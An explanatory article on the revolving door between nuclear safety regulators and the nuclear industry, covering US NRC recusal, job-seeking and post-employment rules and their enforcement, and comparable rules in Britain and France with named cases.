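# The revolving door between nuclear regulators and the nuclear industry, and the rules that restrict it

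## How people move between nuclear regulators and the companies they regulate

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates, in either direction. In nuclear power, one person can move both ways in a single career. An engineer might learn to run a reactor on a navy submarine, work for an electricity company, inspect power plants for the government, and then advise the companies she used to inspect. Critics say such careers make regulators lenient toward the industry. Defenders answer that hardly anyone else knows enough about reactors to inspect them. Some governments restrict these moves lightly, while others go as far as forbidding people to take the new job. Whether governments should restrict them depends on how much harm the moves do and how much knowledge they bring.

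### The work, and the people who can do it

A nuclear regulator decides who may build and run a reactor (licensing), checks what they do (inspection), and corrects or fines them when they break the rules (enforcement). In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this work, led by up to five commissioners. A licensee is a company that has a regulator's permission to build or run a nuclear facility, or to use nuclear material. Vendors are companies that design or supply reactors, fuel and components.

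Nuclear safety regulation leaves a lot to discretion. In 1956 C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the government's panel of outside reactor experts, told Congress that deciding whether a hazard is acceptably low is "a matter of competent judgment". Walker and Wellock (2010), both historians on the NRC's staff, quote him in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. One example of such judgment came to light after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. NRC reviewers had closely examined components labeled "safety-related" and mostly ignored the rest. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a twelve-member panel that investigated for President Carter, considered this either/or distinction inappropriate. It found that the plant's relief valve did not have the label because a second valve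 stood behind it as a backup, and that the second valve did not have it because the relief valve stood in front. During the accident the relief valve stuck open and let coolant pour out of the reactor.

The utility proposed which components deserved the label, and the NRC had no precise criteria for judging the proposal. A reviewer could have accepted or rejected the circular argument about the valves without breaking a rule. His sympathies, or a few years spent working in a plant, could influence a decision like that.

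Inspectors and enforcement staff have similar discretion. Shortly before the accident, the reactor's principal inspector completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment. Federal auditors reported early in 1979 that the NRC sometimes reduced fines to spare a licensee financial hardship. After the accident, Walker and Wellock write, the agency expanded its resident inspector programme to put at least two inspectors at each site. Resident inspectors work permanently at one plant, so they see far more of it than a visitor would, but they also work among the people they inspect.

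Few people have the training to work for a nuclear regulator or the companies it regulates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 16,600 nuclear engineering jobs in the United States in 2025, according to its profile *Nuclear Engineers*, updated in August 2026. Nuclear power generators had 21% of these jobs, scientific research and development firms 20%, the federal government 17%, and engineering services firms, including consultancies, 15%. The federal share covers the military and national laboratories as well as the regulator. Some nuclear engineers train in the military, often in the navy. Law firms that argue licensing cases recruit from the same small pool of people, though they mostly hire lawyers.

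The supply of new nuclear engineers is small. The *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey* by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) counted 454 bachelor's degrees in nuclear engineering in 2022, 25% fewer than in 2012. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 800 openings a year for nuclear engineers up to 2035, mainly to replace people who retire or change occupation. The comparison is rough because people also enter the field with higher degrees or from other branches of engineering, and ORISE (2024) reported that doctorates in nuclear engineering had reached their highest number since 1966. Regulators can also hire mechanical and electrical engineers. But people gain experience of running a commercial reactor by working at one, and licensees own those reactors.

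Higher pay draws nuclear engineers from government to industry. In May 2025, the median nuclear engineer earned $118,440 in the federal government and $134,250 at nuclear power generators. Research and engineering firms paid even more. The federal figure is not specific to the NRC, so the gap there may differ. Many of the better-paid nuclear jobs open to government engineers are at licensees, vendors or firms that work for them.

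### Kinds of move

An entry move takes someone from industry into the regulator. For example, a shift supervisor at a power plant might become an examiner of reactor operators. An exit move takes someone from the regulator to a regulated company, or to someone who works for one. An inspector might leave to manage a utility's dealings with the regulator. Some people make repeated moves. A lawyer who represents vendors might join the regulator's legal office for a few years, then return to the old firm with a better understanding of how its staff think.

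An employee on secondment works temporarily for another organisation but keeps a post at home to return to, so she may remain loyal to her original employer. A vendor might lend a fuel specialist to a regulator that has none. Government bodies also lend staff to each other. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff. One participant said that NRC staff had gone to help the Department of Energy review reactor designs. No company is involved in such a loan, but the department also develops nuclear technology, so the loan comes close to mixing promotion with regulation.

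A consultant can have the same conflict of interest without changing jobs, by advising the regulator and a licensee in the same year. *Staffing, Training, and Technical Support for Startup of a Nuclear Safety Regulatory Program*, a guide for countries setting up a regulator, warns about outside experts in this position and treats even the appearance of a conflict as a problem.

The direction of a move affects when harm could occur. Someone who joins a regulator from industry brings old ties, which may fade. When an official leaves for industry, much of the possible harm comes before the move, while they are still in office and the next job is only a prospect. Afterwards, the remaining risk is that they use old friendships and inside knowledge.

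### Three ways a move could do harm

Critics of the revolving door often talk about regulatory capture, meaning regulation that persistently serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Job moves are one possible cause of capture, but a regulator can also lose its independence without anyone changing jobs. For example, the former officials in Bowen and Ponangi's summary were worried mainly about pressure from the White House. Their concerns were the removal of an NRC commissioner in 2025 and an administration official's instruction to "rubber-stamp" designs that the Department of Energy had already licensed. They spoke anonymously and in defence of their old agency, so their account gives one side of the dispute.

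The crudest way a move between regulator and company can cause harm is through a favour traded for a job, as when an inspector drops a finding and the licensee hires him in exchange. Because the trade involves two parties and a particular decision, it can leave evidence for an investigator to look for, such as emails, dates and witnesses.

An official who hopes for an industry job may go easier on a company without any agreement between them, and the company may never know. For example, an inspector might write up a violation as minor because she wants a reputation for being reasonable. Any one such decision is defensible, so the problem, if it exists, should show up as a pattern across many officials. Even the direction of that pattern is debatable, since some economic models predict that ambitious officials will be tougher to show their skill.

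Regulators can share the industry's outlook without being offered a job there or wanting one. Someone who has spent fifteen years in power plants may believe that they are safe and that one more requirement would cost more than it is worth. She may also be right, which makes this harm the hardest to separate from expertise. The President's Commission described how, after years of operation with no evidence of injury to the public, the belief that plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction", and regulators and companies then failed to take steps that could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

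### The knowledge that industry people bring

The argument for hiring from industry despite these harms is that it brings in technical knowledge the regulator lacks. The President's Commission offers some support for this. It found that the NRC had few staff to supervise the licensing of reactor operators, and that many of those staff had never worked in a power plant. They were therefore limited to fairly routine examinations and spot checks, and the agency missed basic faults in the emergency procedures at Three Mile Island. The Commission cited both the small staff and their lack of experience, so its findings do not show how much experienced recruits alone would have helped.

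Other parts of the same investigation suggest that hiring from industry can bring in people who understand a danger but does not make their superiors listen to them. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, another US plant, cut off emergency cooling water during an incident, much as the Three Mile Island crew would do in 1979. An NRC inspector raised the problem in 1978. According to the President's Commission, he made no progress for about five months, then went directly to two commissioners, who thought the problem worth exploring, one week before the Three Mile Island accident. At the vendor, Babcock & Wilcox, a senior engineer had urged clear new instructions for operators 13 months before the accident, but none followed. Both the regulator and the industry therefore already employed someone who understood the danger.

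### The split of 1974 and what survived it

The United States had already tried to deal with a promotional outlook by reorganising the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge these duties incompatible within a single agency. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby feared that unnecessary regulation would leave the new technology "killed aborning". In 1956 the AEC moved to let a group of utilities build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie despite its expert panel's reservations. By the early 1970s one critic was comparing the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse.

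President Nixon wanted a change for a different reason. After the 1973 oil embargo, he asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants and, presumably, do it faster. The split therefore suited both people who wanted stricter regulation and people who wanted quicker approvals. In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Congress declared it in the public interest to separate licensing and regulation from the AEC's other functions. The Act abolished the AEC and created two agencies, one for research and development and the NRC for regulation. President Ford signed it on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, a history of the breakup (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

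Congress also transferred the AEC's regulatory officers and staff to the new NRC along with their functions. Four years later the President's Commission found "some of the old promotional philosophy" in the NRC's practices and in key officers below the top level. It thought the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. A serving commissioner described the NRC as "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The NRC had considered requiring extra instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but opposition from the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, delayed them. At Three Mile Island, the lack of temperature readings from such instruments added to the confusion in the control room.

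This is decent evidence that an outlook can survive a change in the law. It is weaker evidence about the revolving door, because the panel traced the outlook to the AEC, a government agency, and not to people hired from utilities. The split also did some good. Walker and Wellock argue that the NRC, unlike the AEC's regulatory staff, had the final word on safety, so plans to develop nuclear power could less easily override it. The panel proposed replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the NRC, who would be free to bring in "new blood", but Congress kept the commissioners. Because the field is so small, many of the new people would have come from the industry anyway.

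### The main restrictions

Rules on individual officials are narrower than a reorganisation. There are a handful of types, which countries combine in different ways. Several involve a cooling-off period, a fixed time after leaving office during which a restriction applies.

| Restriction | What it requires | Harm it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | An official withdraws from a decision because of a personal, financial or past employment tie | Favours to a company where the official has worked, holds a stake or hopes to work |
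| Limits on job talks | An official may not discuss a job with a company while handling its affairs, or must report the talks and step aside | A favour traded for a job; softer conduct once a particular employer is in view |
| Contact ban | A former official may take the job but may not lobby or represent the employer before the government | Favours from old colleagues; indirectly, softer conduct in hope of a job |
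| Employment ban | A former official may not take the job at all, usually for a fixed time | A favour traded for a job; softer conduct in hope of one |
| Prior approval | An official needs consent for a new job from a reviewer, who can refuse or set conditions | A favour traded for a job, case by case |

A contact ban works best when a company hires a former official for access to her old colleagues. The ban then removes most of her value to the company, and with it most of her reason to be lenient while she is still at the regulator. It changes little when the company wants someone who can prepare a sound licence application, because she can do that without ever meeting the regulator.

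An employment ban closes that gap, but a short ban may only delay the move to industry, and a long one could deter people from joining the regulator at all. Engineers who expect to leave government one day would also have to leave much of their field. The smaller the labour pool, the more serious this problem is.

None of the five measures does much about the outlook that regulators share with the industry. Recusal comes closest because it keeps a recruit from industry off her former employer's cases, but she can still apply the same assumptions to every other plant in the country.

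## United States rules on joining, serving at and leaving the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

US federal law relies on recusal, limits on job talks and contact bans, and rarely stops an official from taking a job. *Life After NRC*, a leaflet for staff, tells them they can "work for anyone, even an NRC licensee" (NRC, 2021). It repeats the reasoning in the government-wide regulations that a flow of skilled people can make dealings between government and business more efficient.

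The rules are easiest to understand by following one hypothetical career. An engineer leaves a utility for the NRC, works as a resident inspector, is promoted to a senior post overseeing the review of a reactor application, and then joins the company that applied.

### Joining from a utility

The general ethics rules for federal staff, which begin at *§ 2635.501* of the Code of Federal Regulations, keep a recruit away from some of her former employer's business for a year. They apply to any "particular matter involving specific parties", which means a case with an identifiable company or person in it. The rules on leaving use the same phrase. NRC's *Post-Employment Restrictions*, a public summary, gives licence applications, contracts, investigations and enforcement actions as examples, and excludes rulemaking, legislation and general policy. So the engineer should normally stay off an inspection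 of her old plant in her first months, but she could help to write a rule that the plant would have to follow.

The year starts on the day she resigned from the utility. If she took three months off before joining the NRC, only nine months of recusal remain.

To decide whether to recuse herself, the engineer has to ask whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. In a similar example in NRC guidance, a reasonable person would question the impartiality of an employee who inspects a licensee she worked for within the past year. Even then, an agency official can authorise the engineer to take part if the government's need for her outweighs the doubt about her impartiality. The official may consider how sensitive the case is, how much discretion she would have, and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else, but may not consider her reputation for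 honesty. In one of the regulation's examples, a recruit to the securities regulator probably could not investigate his old brokerage for insider trading, but might be allowed to review one of its routine filings.

The difficulty of reassigning work could be an important factor at the NRC, because a specialist in reactor fuel may have few colleagues who can replace her. The exception is therefore likely to matter most in fields with the fewest experts.

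The limits are stricter when money from the old employer is involved. If the utility gave the engineer a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning that she was going into government, she must stay out of its cases for two years from the date of the payment. A payment under the utility's ordinary benefits programme does not count. If she still has a financial stake in the company, a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars her from working on matters that would affect that stake for as long as she holds it, unless she has a waiver or an exemption.

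The NRC's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also forbid certain staff, their spouses and their minor children to own shares or bonds in companies on a list that the agency publishes at least once a year. The ban applies to commissioners, senior executives and any other staff whose duties the NRC thinks require it. The list includes reactor owners and applicants, vendors, engineering firms that serve nuclear plants, fuel companies and the parent companies of any of these. It also includes energy funds with more than 25% of their assets in such companies.

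An engineer with shares from a utility's employee plan would have 90 days to sell them after her appointment to one of these posts. Until she sold, she would have to withdraw from matters that could affect their value. The NRC's chairman can allow more time in cases of undue hardship, or let her keep the shares if, for example, a legal constraint prevents the sale.

The same standards require staff to get written permission before doing paid outside work for a licensee, an applicant, an NRC contractor, a nuclear trade association or a law firm that regularly appears before the agency. This requirement does not apply to "special government employees", who include the NRC's temporary consultants and advisory committee members, the people most likely to advise a regulator and a licensee in the same year. The recusal rules still apply to them.

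### Living near the plant

As a resident inspector, the engineer would work every day beside people whose careers resemble her own. The NRC's inspection manual addresses the risk this creates in a chapter titled *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, last revised in March 2025. It defines an objective inspector as one who is "free from both partiality and antagonism" toward a licensee or vendor, so hostility breaches the standard as much as favouritism does.

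The main remedies are work at other sites and supervision. Each resident inspector must spend at least one week of every calendar year inspecting at another site. Managers must watch each inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable, and assess the inspector's objectivity in the annual review. Their criteria include whether the inspector independently verifies what the licensee says, a step that the principal inspector at Three Mile Island skipped shortly before the accident.

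Managers also ask the licensee what it thinks of NRC staff, including whether there have been significant conflicts over findings. They must check that a complaint is valid before they act on it. This is a sensible way to find out about an inspector who bullies people or gets things wrong, but it also gives a cautious inspector another reason to write up a violation as minor, because the company's opinion of her reaches her boss.

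A separate chapter, NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025), deals with life outside work. Residents usually live in the towns around their plants, so the rules allow for contact with neighbours who work there. An inspector may:

- eat in the plant's general cafeteria at normal prices, join an informal coffee club or use a credit union associated with the licensee;
- buy a house from a plant employee on the open market, though not from the licensee itself;
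- inspect a neighbour's routine work, though she should seek guidance before a critical evaluation.

An inspector should avoid company picnics unless she attends in an official capacity, and she should consult her managers before befriending someone who works for a licensee. The chapter notes that such friends may include former NRC employees, who are among the people an inspector is most likely to know at a plant.

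The NRC has also long tried to limit how long a resident inspector stays at one site. It began stationing residents at plants in 1978 and planned to move each of them at least every five years. *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the agency had not yet enforced the plan. A move would cost the average resident about $7,700 of their own money, and the NRC feared that many would resign. An NRC staff paper (1997) reported that attrition among residents had risen for four straight years and that their average experience had fallen.

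From that year until September 2025 the limit was seven years, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog. In 2024 the NRC issued guidance that allowed exceptions, but another part of its manual still set a strict limit. The Inspector General found that this inconsistency could undermine public confidence and create the appearance of a conflict of interest. In response, the NRC dropped the strict limit from the objectivity chapter. Under the March 2025 text, residents whose performance is acceptable may work at any number of sites and stay in the job for any number of years.

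Inspection Manual Chapter 2515, on reactor inspection, still limits how many years resident inspectors can serve at one site, but the limit is now longer and has exceptions. On 16 September 2025 the commissioners raised it from seven years to ten because of "continued difficulty in staffing" the programme, as their secretary, Carrie Safford (2025), recorded in *Staff Requirements*. Christopher Hanson (2025) had voted for the change in June, arguing in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that forcing inspectors to move every seven years made the posts hard to fill.

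The NRC made the same change for resident inspectors at nuclear fuel plants in June 2026. Under the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), a promotion at the same site does not restart the ten-year limit, and inspectors should not normally return to a plant even after working elsewhere. A deputy executive director must approve most extensions beyond ten years.

NRC staff argued that the agency had enough safeguards to detect any loss of objectivity from longer tours. There is little public evidence either way. The commissioners asked for a later review of the change, but only of how it affected recruitment and retention. The agency's own measure of "resident inspector objectivity through diverse experience", which presumably reflects the visits to other sites, was rated red for 2025, the worst of three grades. David Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment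 Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, attributed the rating to the government shutdown late that year and expected the measure to recover. The explanation is plausible and one year does not establish a trend, but the ten-year limit makes those visits more important.

### Looking for the next job

Years later, the engineer is a senior manager, and a company with a reactor application before her office asks whether she wants to work there. If she starts to negotiate, she must stop working on the application. Section 208 makes it a crime for an official to participate personally and substantially in a matter that she knows would directly and predictably affect the finances of a company with which she is negotiating or has arranged a job. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires recusal for job-seeking that falls short of negotiation, such as sending the company a CV.

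Section 208 is broader than the one-year recusal for recruits because it can cover matters without specific parties, such as a rule aimed at a small group of companies. It also applies to commissioners, and the NRC's Inspector General investigated Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield over votes he cast while looking for work.

The rule applies only when an official is seeking work with a particular employer. Someone who expects to work in industry one day but has approached nobody can keep handling every licensee's cases. Compliance can also be awkward in a field with so few employers. A manager who applies to four utilities has to withdraw from matters involving all four, and her colleagues will probably guess why. That gives her a reason to delay applying until she is ready to leave, or to keep quiet about her search.

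### Three bans after leaving

After the engineer resigns, another criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 207, applies to her. NRC's *Summary of Major Post-Employment Restrictions* describes the law's three main bans. All three prohibit a former employee from knowingly contacting or appearing before federal officials on someone else's behalf with the intent to influence them. The bans differ in which people and matters they cover and how long they last.

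| Ban | Who it covers | Which business | Whom she may not lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All former staff | Cases with specific parties in which she took a personal and substantial part | Any federal agency or court |
| Two years | Former supervisors | Cases with specific parties that were pending under her responsibility in her last year | Any federal agency or court |
| One year | Former senior staff | Any NRC business, including general rules | The NRC |

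The lifetime ban applies to a former NRC employee only if her involvement in a case was significant and more than perfunctory. Making a decision, recommending or advising can count as involvement, and so can directing a subordinate's work. The ban applies to a case rather than to a company, so in practice it ends when the case does.

The two-year ban covers cases that a supervisor had authority over but did not work on. In an example from the NRC, a supervisor assigns a proposed licence amendment to a subordinate and retires within the year. For two years, he may not represent the licensee on that amendment, even though he had nothing to do with its substance.

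The one-year ban applies to anyone whose basic pay was at least 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top federal officials. In 2026 that comes to about $197,000, before locality adjustments and bonuses. At the NRC, the ban generally covers presidential appointees and members of the Senior Executive Service, according to the agency's *Enforcement of Post-Employment Restrictions* (Management Directive 7.12, 2023). Employees paid less than the threshold can lobby the agency immediately after leaving, on any case they neither worked on nor supervised. Because the cut-off is sharp, economists have used it to test whether the ban changes how officials regulate.

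Former NRC staff may still phone an old colleague socially, ask for a public document, check the status of an application or represent themselves. Even former senior staff may meet NRC officials at a nuclear plant during their first year after leaving, as long as they do not try to influence the officials on agency business. A meeting can be hard to classify, because attendance alone counts as an appearance if the circumstances make clear that the former employee came to influence the government.

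The largest gap is that the bans allow "behind-the-scenes" work. According to the NRC leaflet, a former employee could write a paper for her new employer about a matter she had handled, and name the NRC staff the company should contact, as long as she doesn't contact them herself. This may be the most valuable help she can give a nuclear applicant, because she knows which of the reviewers' doubts are serious and what evidence would settle them, and a colleague can present the answers. Her work could make the application safer as well as more persuasive, since a company that understands the regulator's concerns may address them earlier.

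Another gap is that a former official may represent a company in a proceeding about general rules that she helped to write, although senior staff must wait a year. By April 2026, for example, NRC staff had recommended changes to the basic inspection programme for all reactors, according to Aird. An employee below the pay threshold who worked on those recommendations could resign and argue a utility's position on them the next day. But she could never represent the utility over a fine that she had played a substantial part in imposing, even though a single fine affects far fewer plants than the inspection programme does.

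Federal law contains a narrow employment ban that applies only to purchasing. An official who awarded a contract of more than $10 million, or held certain other posts on it, may not accept pay from the contractor for one year. The ban does not cover reactor approvals, so an NRC manager who recommended approval of a multibillion-dollar reactor can go to work for its owner immediately. The law is also stricter about foreign governments, which former senior staff may not advise on influencing US officials for one year. Congress was therefore willing to restrict behind-the-scenes work when it saw a large enough danger.

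### From reviewing an application to working for the applicant

Suppose the engineer was paid above the threshold and directed the NRC's review of a company's application to build a reactor. The company had also requested a licence amendment for an older plant. That request was pending in her division during her last year at the NRC, but she took no part in it. She now joins the company and avoids purchasing and foreign work. The rules would apply to her as follows on four dates.

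| What she wants to do for the company | Day 1 | Month 6 | Month 13 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job, draft documents and advise colleagues on the new reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argue for the new reactor before the NRC | No | No | No | No |
| Argue for the older plant's amendment before the NRC | No | No | No | Yes |
| Comment to the NRC on a proposed rule for all reactors | No | No | Yes | Yes |
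| Ask the Department of Energy for a loan unconnected with her NRC work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

She can lead the company's work on the application from day 1, provided that other people sign the letters and attend the meetings, and the same rules still apply in month 6. In month 13 the one-year ban has expired, so she can meet her old colleagues about new cases and general policy. By year 3 she can also argue for the amendment. She still cannot argue for the new reactor. Calling the Department of Energy or testifying in court to win support for it could break the law, just as calling the NRC could.

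If she had only had formal authority over the reactor review, and a deputy had run it without her direction, the two-year ban would apply instead of the lifetime one. She could then present the application to the NRC in person by year 3. The length of the ban therefore depends on how closely a manager was involved in a review, which the agency may have to reconstruct years later from emails and meeting notes. This distinction also gives managers a reason to stay out of cases they might one day want to work on.

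### Enforcement since 2023

Management Directive 7.12 sets out what the NRC does about a suspected breach. If the engineer calls a reviewer eight months after leaving to argue for the new reactor, the reviewer does nothing wrong by answering, because the duty to comply falls on the former employee. The reviewer should then report the call to the Inspector General, who decides whether to investigate.

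The Inspector General reports any violation to the Office of Government Ethics and the Justice Department. The Justice Department can prosecute, seek a civil penalty or ask a court for an injunction. Until the department decides whether to act, the NRC must coordinate any action of its own with prosecutors to avoid prejudicing their case. If they decline to proceed, a senior NRC manager reviews the report with the agency's lawyers.

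On 21 September 2023, the NRC removed its procedures for a formal administrative hearing from the directive and replaced them with informal steps. The manager can write to the former employee to explain the agency's position, or tell staff not to discuss the case with that person. If the NRC based a decision partly on a forbidden communication, the manager can also consider whether the decision needs correcting.

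These steps are simpler than a hearing, and correcting a tainted decision probably matters more for safety than punishing the caller. But none of the listed steps is a penalty, so punishment depends largely on whether federal prosecutors decide to pursue a case over a phone call. Settlements can be small. The NRC leaflet describes a former senior official at another agency who, within a year of resigning, arranged and attended a meeting between that agency and a company on whose board she sat. She paid $5,000 to settle the complaint.

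The directive's procedure also relies on someone noticing and reporting the contact. It does not require former staff to register their new jobs or their dealings with the agency. A reviewer who gets a call from a respected former boss may not recognise the call as an offence, or may not want to report her.

### The end of the ethics pledge

Political appointees used to face stricter limits. On his first day in office, President Biden (2021) issued *Executive Order 13989*, which required every appointee in an executive agency to sign an ethics pledge. Management Directive 7.12 provides for the pledge's enforcement against former NRC appointees. Appointees from industry had to stay out of a recent employer's cases for two years from their appointment, according to the Department of the Interior's *Summary of Ethics Pledge for Political Appointees Executive Order No. 13989*. The ordinary rule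 lasts one year from the day they left the old job.

The pledge also lengthened the cooling-off period for appointees who went into lobbying. It added a one-year ban on "shadow lobbying", in which a former official advises lobbyists, as The Hill reported in *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025). That ban partly closed the gap for behind-the-scenes work, but only for appointees.

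President Trump revoked President Biden's ethics order on 20 January 2025 in a repeal of more than 60 presidential actions, according to State and Federal Communications' *Biden's Ethics Executive Order for Appointees Revoked* (2025). He had issued his own ethics pledge in his first term, but this time he did not replace the order when he revoked it, the law firm Akin Gump noted in *Ethics Changes for Trump Administration Appointees*. Watchdog groups later asked him for a new order, the Washington Examiner reported in *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*. He seems not to have issued one, although the clearest accounts date from early in his second term. Without a new pledge, a departing NRC commissioner is as free as any other former senior employee to advise a licensee behind the scenes. Management Directive 7.12 already covers a comparable successor pledge, so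 a president could restore the stricter limits without waiting for the NRC to rewrite its procedures.

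## Rules in Europe, Canada and South Korea, and the international standards

US law mostly controls what former officials do in their new jobs. Britain, France, Finland, South Korea and Canada can also delay or forbid the job itself, at least for some officials. The rules differ a lot in whom they cover. Britain's detailed rules for civil servants, for example, do not apply to employees of its nuclear regulator.

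### United Kingdom

Britain's Business Appointment Rules require civil servants to get prior approval for some jobs they take after leaving, and the reviewer can impose a waiting period. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* lists the concerns behind the system. The first is that the hope of a job with a particular company or "in a specific sector" might influence an official. The US recusal rule for job-seekers does not cover the hope of a job somewhere in a sector.

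The procedure depends on rank.

| Rank | Period after leaving | Jobs that need approval | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries, who run departments, and the grade below them | Two years | All | The prime minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice |
| Other senior civil servants | Two years | Jobs with a link to their official work | Their department |
| Junior civil servants | Normally one year | Jobs with a link to their official work | Their department |

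An official must submit an application if they were responsible, within the past two years, for regulatory decisions that affected the new employer, or if they have had access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Repeated dealings with the employer also require an application, even if they took place early in the official's career.

Permanent secretaries must normally wait at least three months before starting an outside job. They and officials one grade below also face a two-year ban on lobbying the government, though the Commission can shorten or modify the ban. Any applicant's waiting period can last up to two years from the last day of paid service. Reviewers can also tell a former official to stay out of certain parts of the new employer's business. Such a condition could cover the behind-the-scenes work that US law allows.

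The Rules mention no penalty for someone who ignores a condition. Pressure to comply comes from publicity and from the new employer, whom the department must tell about any conditions. Until October 2025, the most senior cases went to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments. After it closed, the Civil Service Commission took over its work on civil servants. In *Advising on exits* (2025), the Commission promised to publish its advice on senior officials once they took up a job or the job became public. It also planned to begin auditing departments' decisions on lower grades in 2026.

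Sir Alex Chisholm's appointment as UK chair of EDF, the French company building the Hinkley Point C power station, went through this process. Chisholm ran the energy department from 2016, the year it struck the Hinkley deal with EDF, until 2020. According to Civil Service World's *Chisholm to become UK chair of energy giant EDF*, ACOBA noted a "direct overlap" between the two roles but considered the risk minimal. He had left the department years earlier. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* of 2023 dealt with a similar move by Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the former national security adviser, to chair the reactor vendor Rolls-Royce SMR. Both men had worked on government policy rather than nuclear safety regulation.

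The Rules do not automatically bind employees of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates the nuclear industry, because under the *Energy Act 2013* (2013) working for ONR "is not service in the civil service". A civil servant on secondment to ONR remains a civil servant, so an engineer on loan from the energy department could need approval to join EDF, while a permanent ONR inspector would not.

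ONR could put similar limits in its own contracts. Its *Framework Document* (2018), an agreement with its sponsoring department, requires a staff code based on a Cabinet Office model. ONR also has a code of conduct for non-executive board members, who oversee the organisation but do not run it. The code (ONR, 2023) requires them to follow any ONR rules on later jobs but does not set out those rules.

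Mark Foy, ONR's most senior official, moved to a nuclear contractor in 2025. He was chief executive and chief nuclear inspector until July, and in October the construction company Laing O’Rourke (2025) announced that he would join its board in November and chair a new safety committee. The company is a main contractor at Hinkley Point C through a joint venture that will also build Sizewell C, according to The Construction Index's *Laing O’Rourke puts nuclear regulator on its board* (2025). The article mentions no approval process or conditions for the move, though ONR may have had its own.

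If the Rules had applied to Foy as they do to a permanent secretary, the minimum three-month wait would have made little difference, since he left in July and was due to start in November. The two-year lobbying ban would have mattered more. Neither restriction would necessarily have stopped him from chairing a safety committee, where his experience could benefit the public as well as the company.

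For people coming from industry, ONR relies on declarations of interest and recusal. In 2021 the government reappointed Sir Simon Lister to ONR's board while he was managing director of BAE Systems Naval Ships (ONR, 2021). Roger Hardy, a former divisional chief executive at the defence company Babcock, joined the board in 2024 (ONR, 2024). Non-executive members do not take licensing decisions, so their ties pose less of a risk than an inspector's would. If one of them declares an interest, the other members decide whether it is serious enough to exclude them from a discussion.

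Outsiders cannot easily tell how well ONR's recusal system works. In *Conflicts of Interest (EDF/NNB) and whistleblowing policies* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, ONR reported that no board member or executive had declared an interest in EDF, Hinkley Point C or Sizewell C since January 2023, and that it therefore held no recusal records for them. Perhaps nobody had a conflict, but recusal depends on people reporting their own ties, so the register would also be empty if someone had failed to do so.

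### France

France uses both prior review and criminal law. For three years after officials give up a supervisory role, Article 432-13 of the Penal Code forbids them to work for, advise or invest in the private companies they supervised. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €200,000 or twice the proceeds, whichever is greater. The ban applies only to companies the official had dealt with, so an inspector could join one she had never supervised.

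France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) reviews moves to the private sector by members of independent authorities and the most senior officials within three years of their leaving office. It can approve a job, approve it with conditions or reject it. For most other staff, the public employer decides first and consults the HATVP if serious doubts remain. Civil servants who ignore a ruling risk disciplinary action or, if they have retired, a temporary cut to their pension.

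At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, a deputy asked how the HATVP would really check compliance with its conditions without more resources.

The most prominent recent nuclear case was a move into the regulator, which these exit rules do not cover. Pierre-Marie Abadie ran Andra, the state agency that manages radioactive waste, from 2014 to November 2024, according to ASNR's *Biography of Pierre Marie Abadie* (2025). He then headed ASN, the nuclear safety authority. In January 2025 ASN merged with its technical support institute to form the present regulator, ASNR, and Abadie stayed in charge. Before joining Andra, he had been the government's representative on the boards of Andra and EDF.

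Andra needs the regulator's approval for its facilities. Under Abadie, it had applied for permission to create Cigéo, a controversial underground repository for long-lived waste. In written answers to parliament before his appointment, published as the Assemblée nationale's *Réponses Questionnaire audition M. Abadie ASN*, he promised to take no part in the commissioners' debates and decisions on Andra or in ASN's opinions on the current national plan for radioactive waste. The other four commissioners would decide without him. He added that the commissioners did not interfere with the staff's technical review.

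One deputy was not reassured and, at Abadie's hearing in the Assemblée nationale, compared him to someone asked to approve the building permit for his own house, while stressing that Abadie's integrity was not in question. Abadie's promise to recuse himself makes a direct favour to Andra much less likely, but the regulator must now decide one of its most important cases without its president. Recusal also cannot remove every indirect influence, because the staff who review Cigéo work for an authority led by the person who submitted the application.

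The reverse case came up later in that parliamentary session, when the Assemblée nationale questioned a candidate to run Andra who had previously worked on Cigéo at ASN. A deputy asked whether the candidate would also need to step aside. The criminal ban probably would not apply to such a move, because it covers private companies and state-owned ones that compete with them, and Andra is a public agency with a mission set by law.

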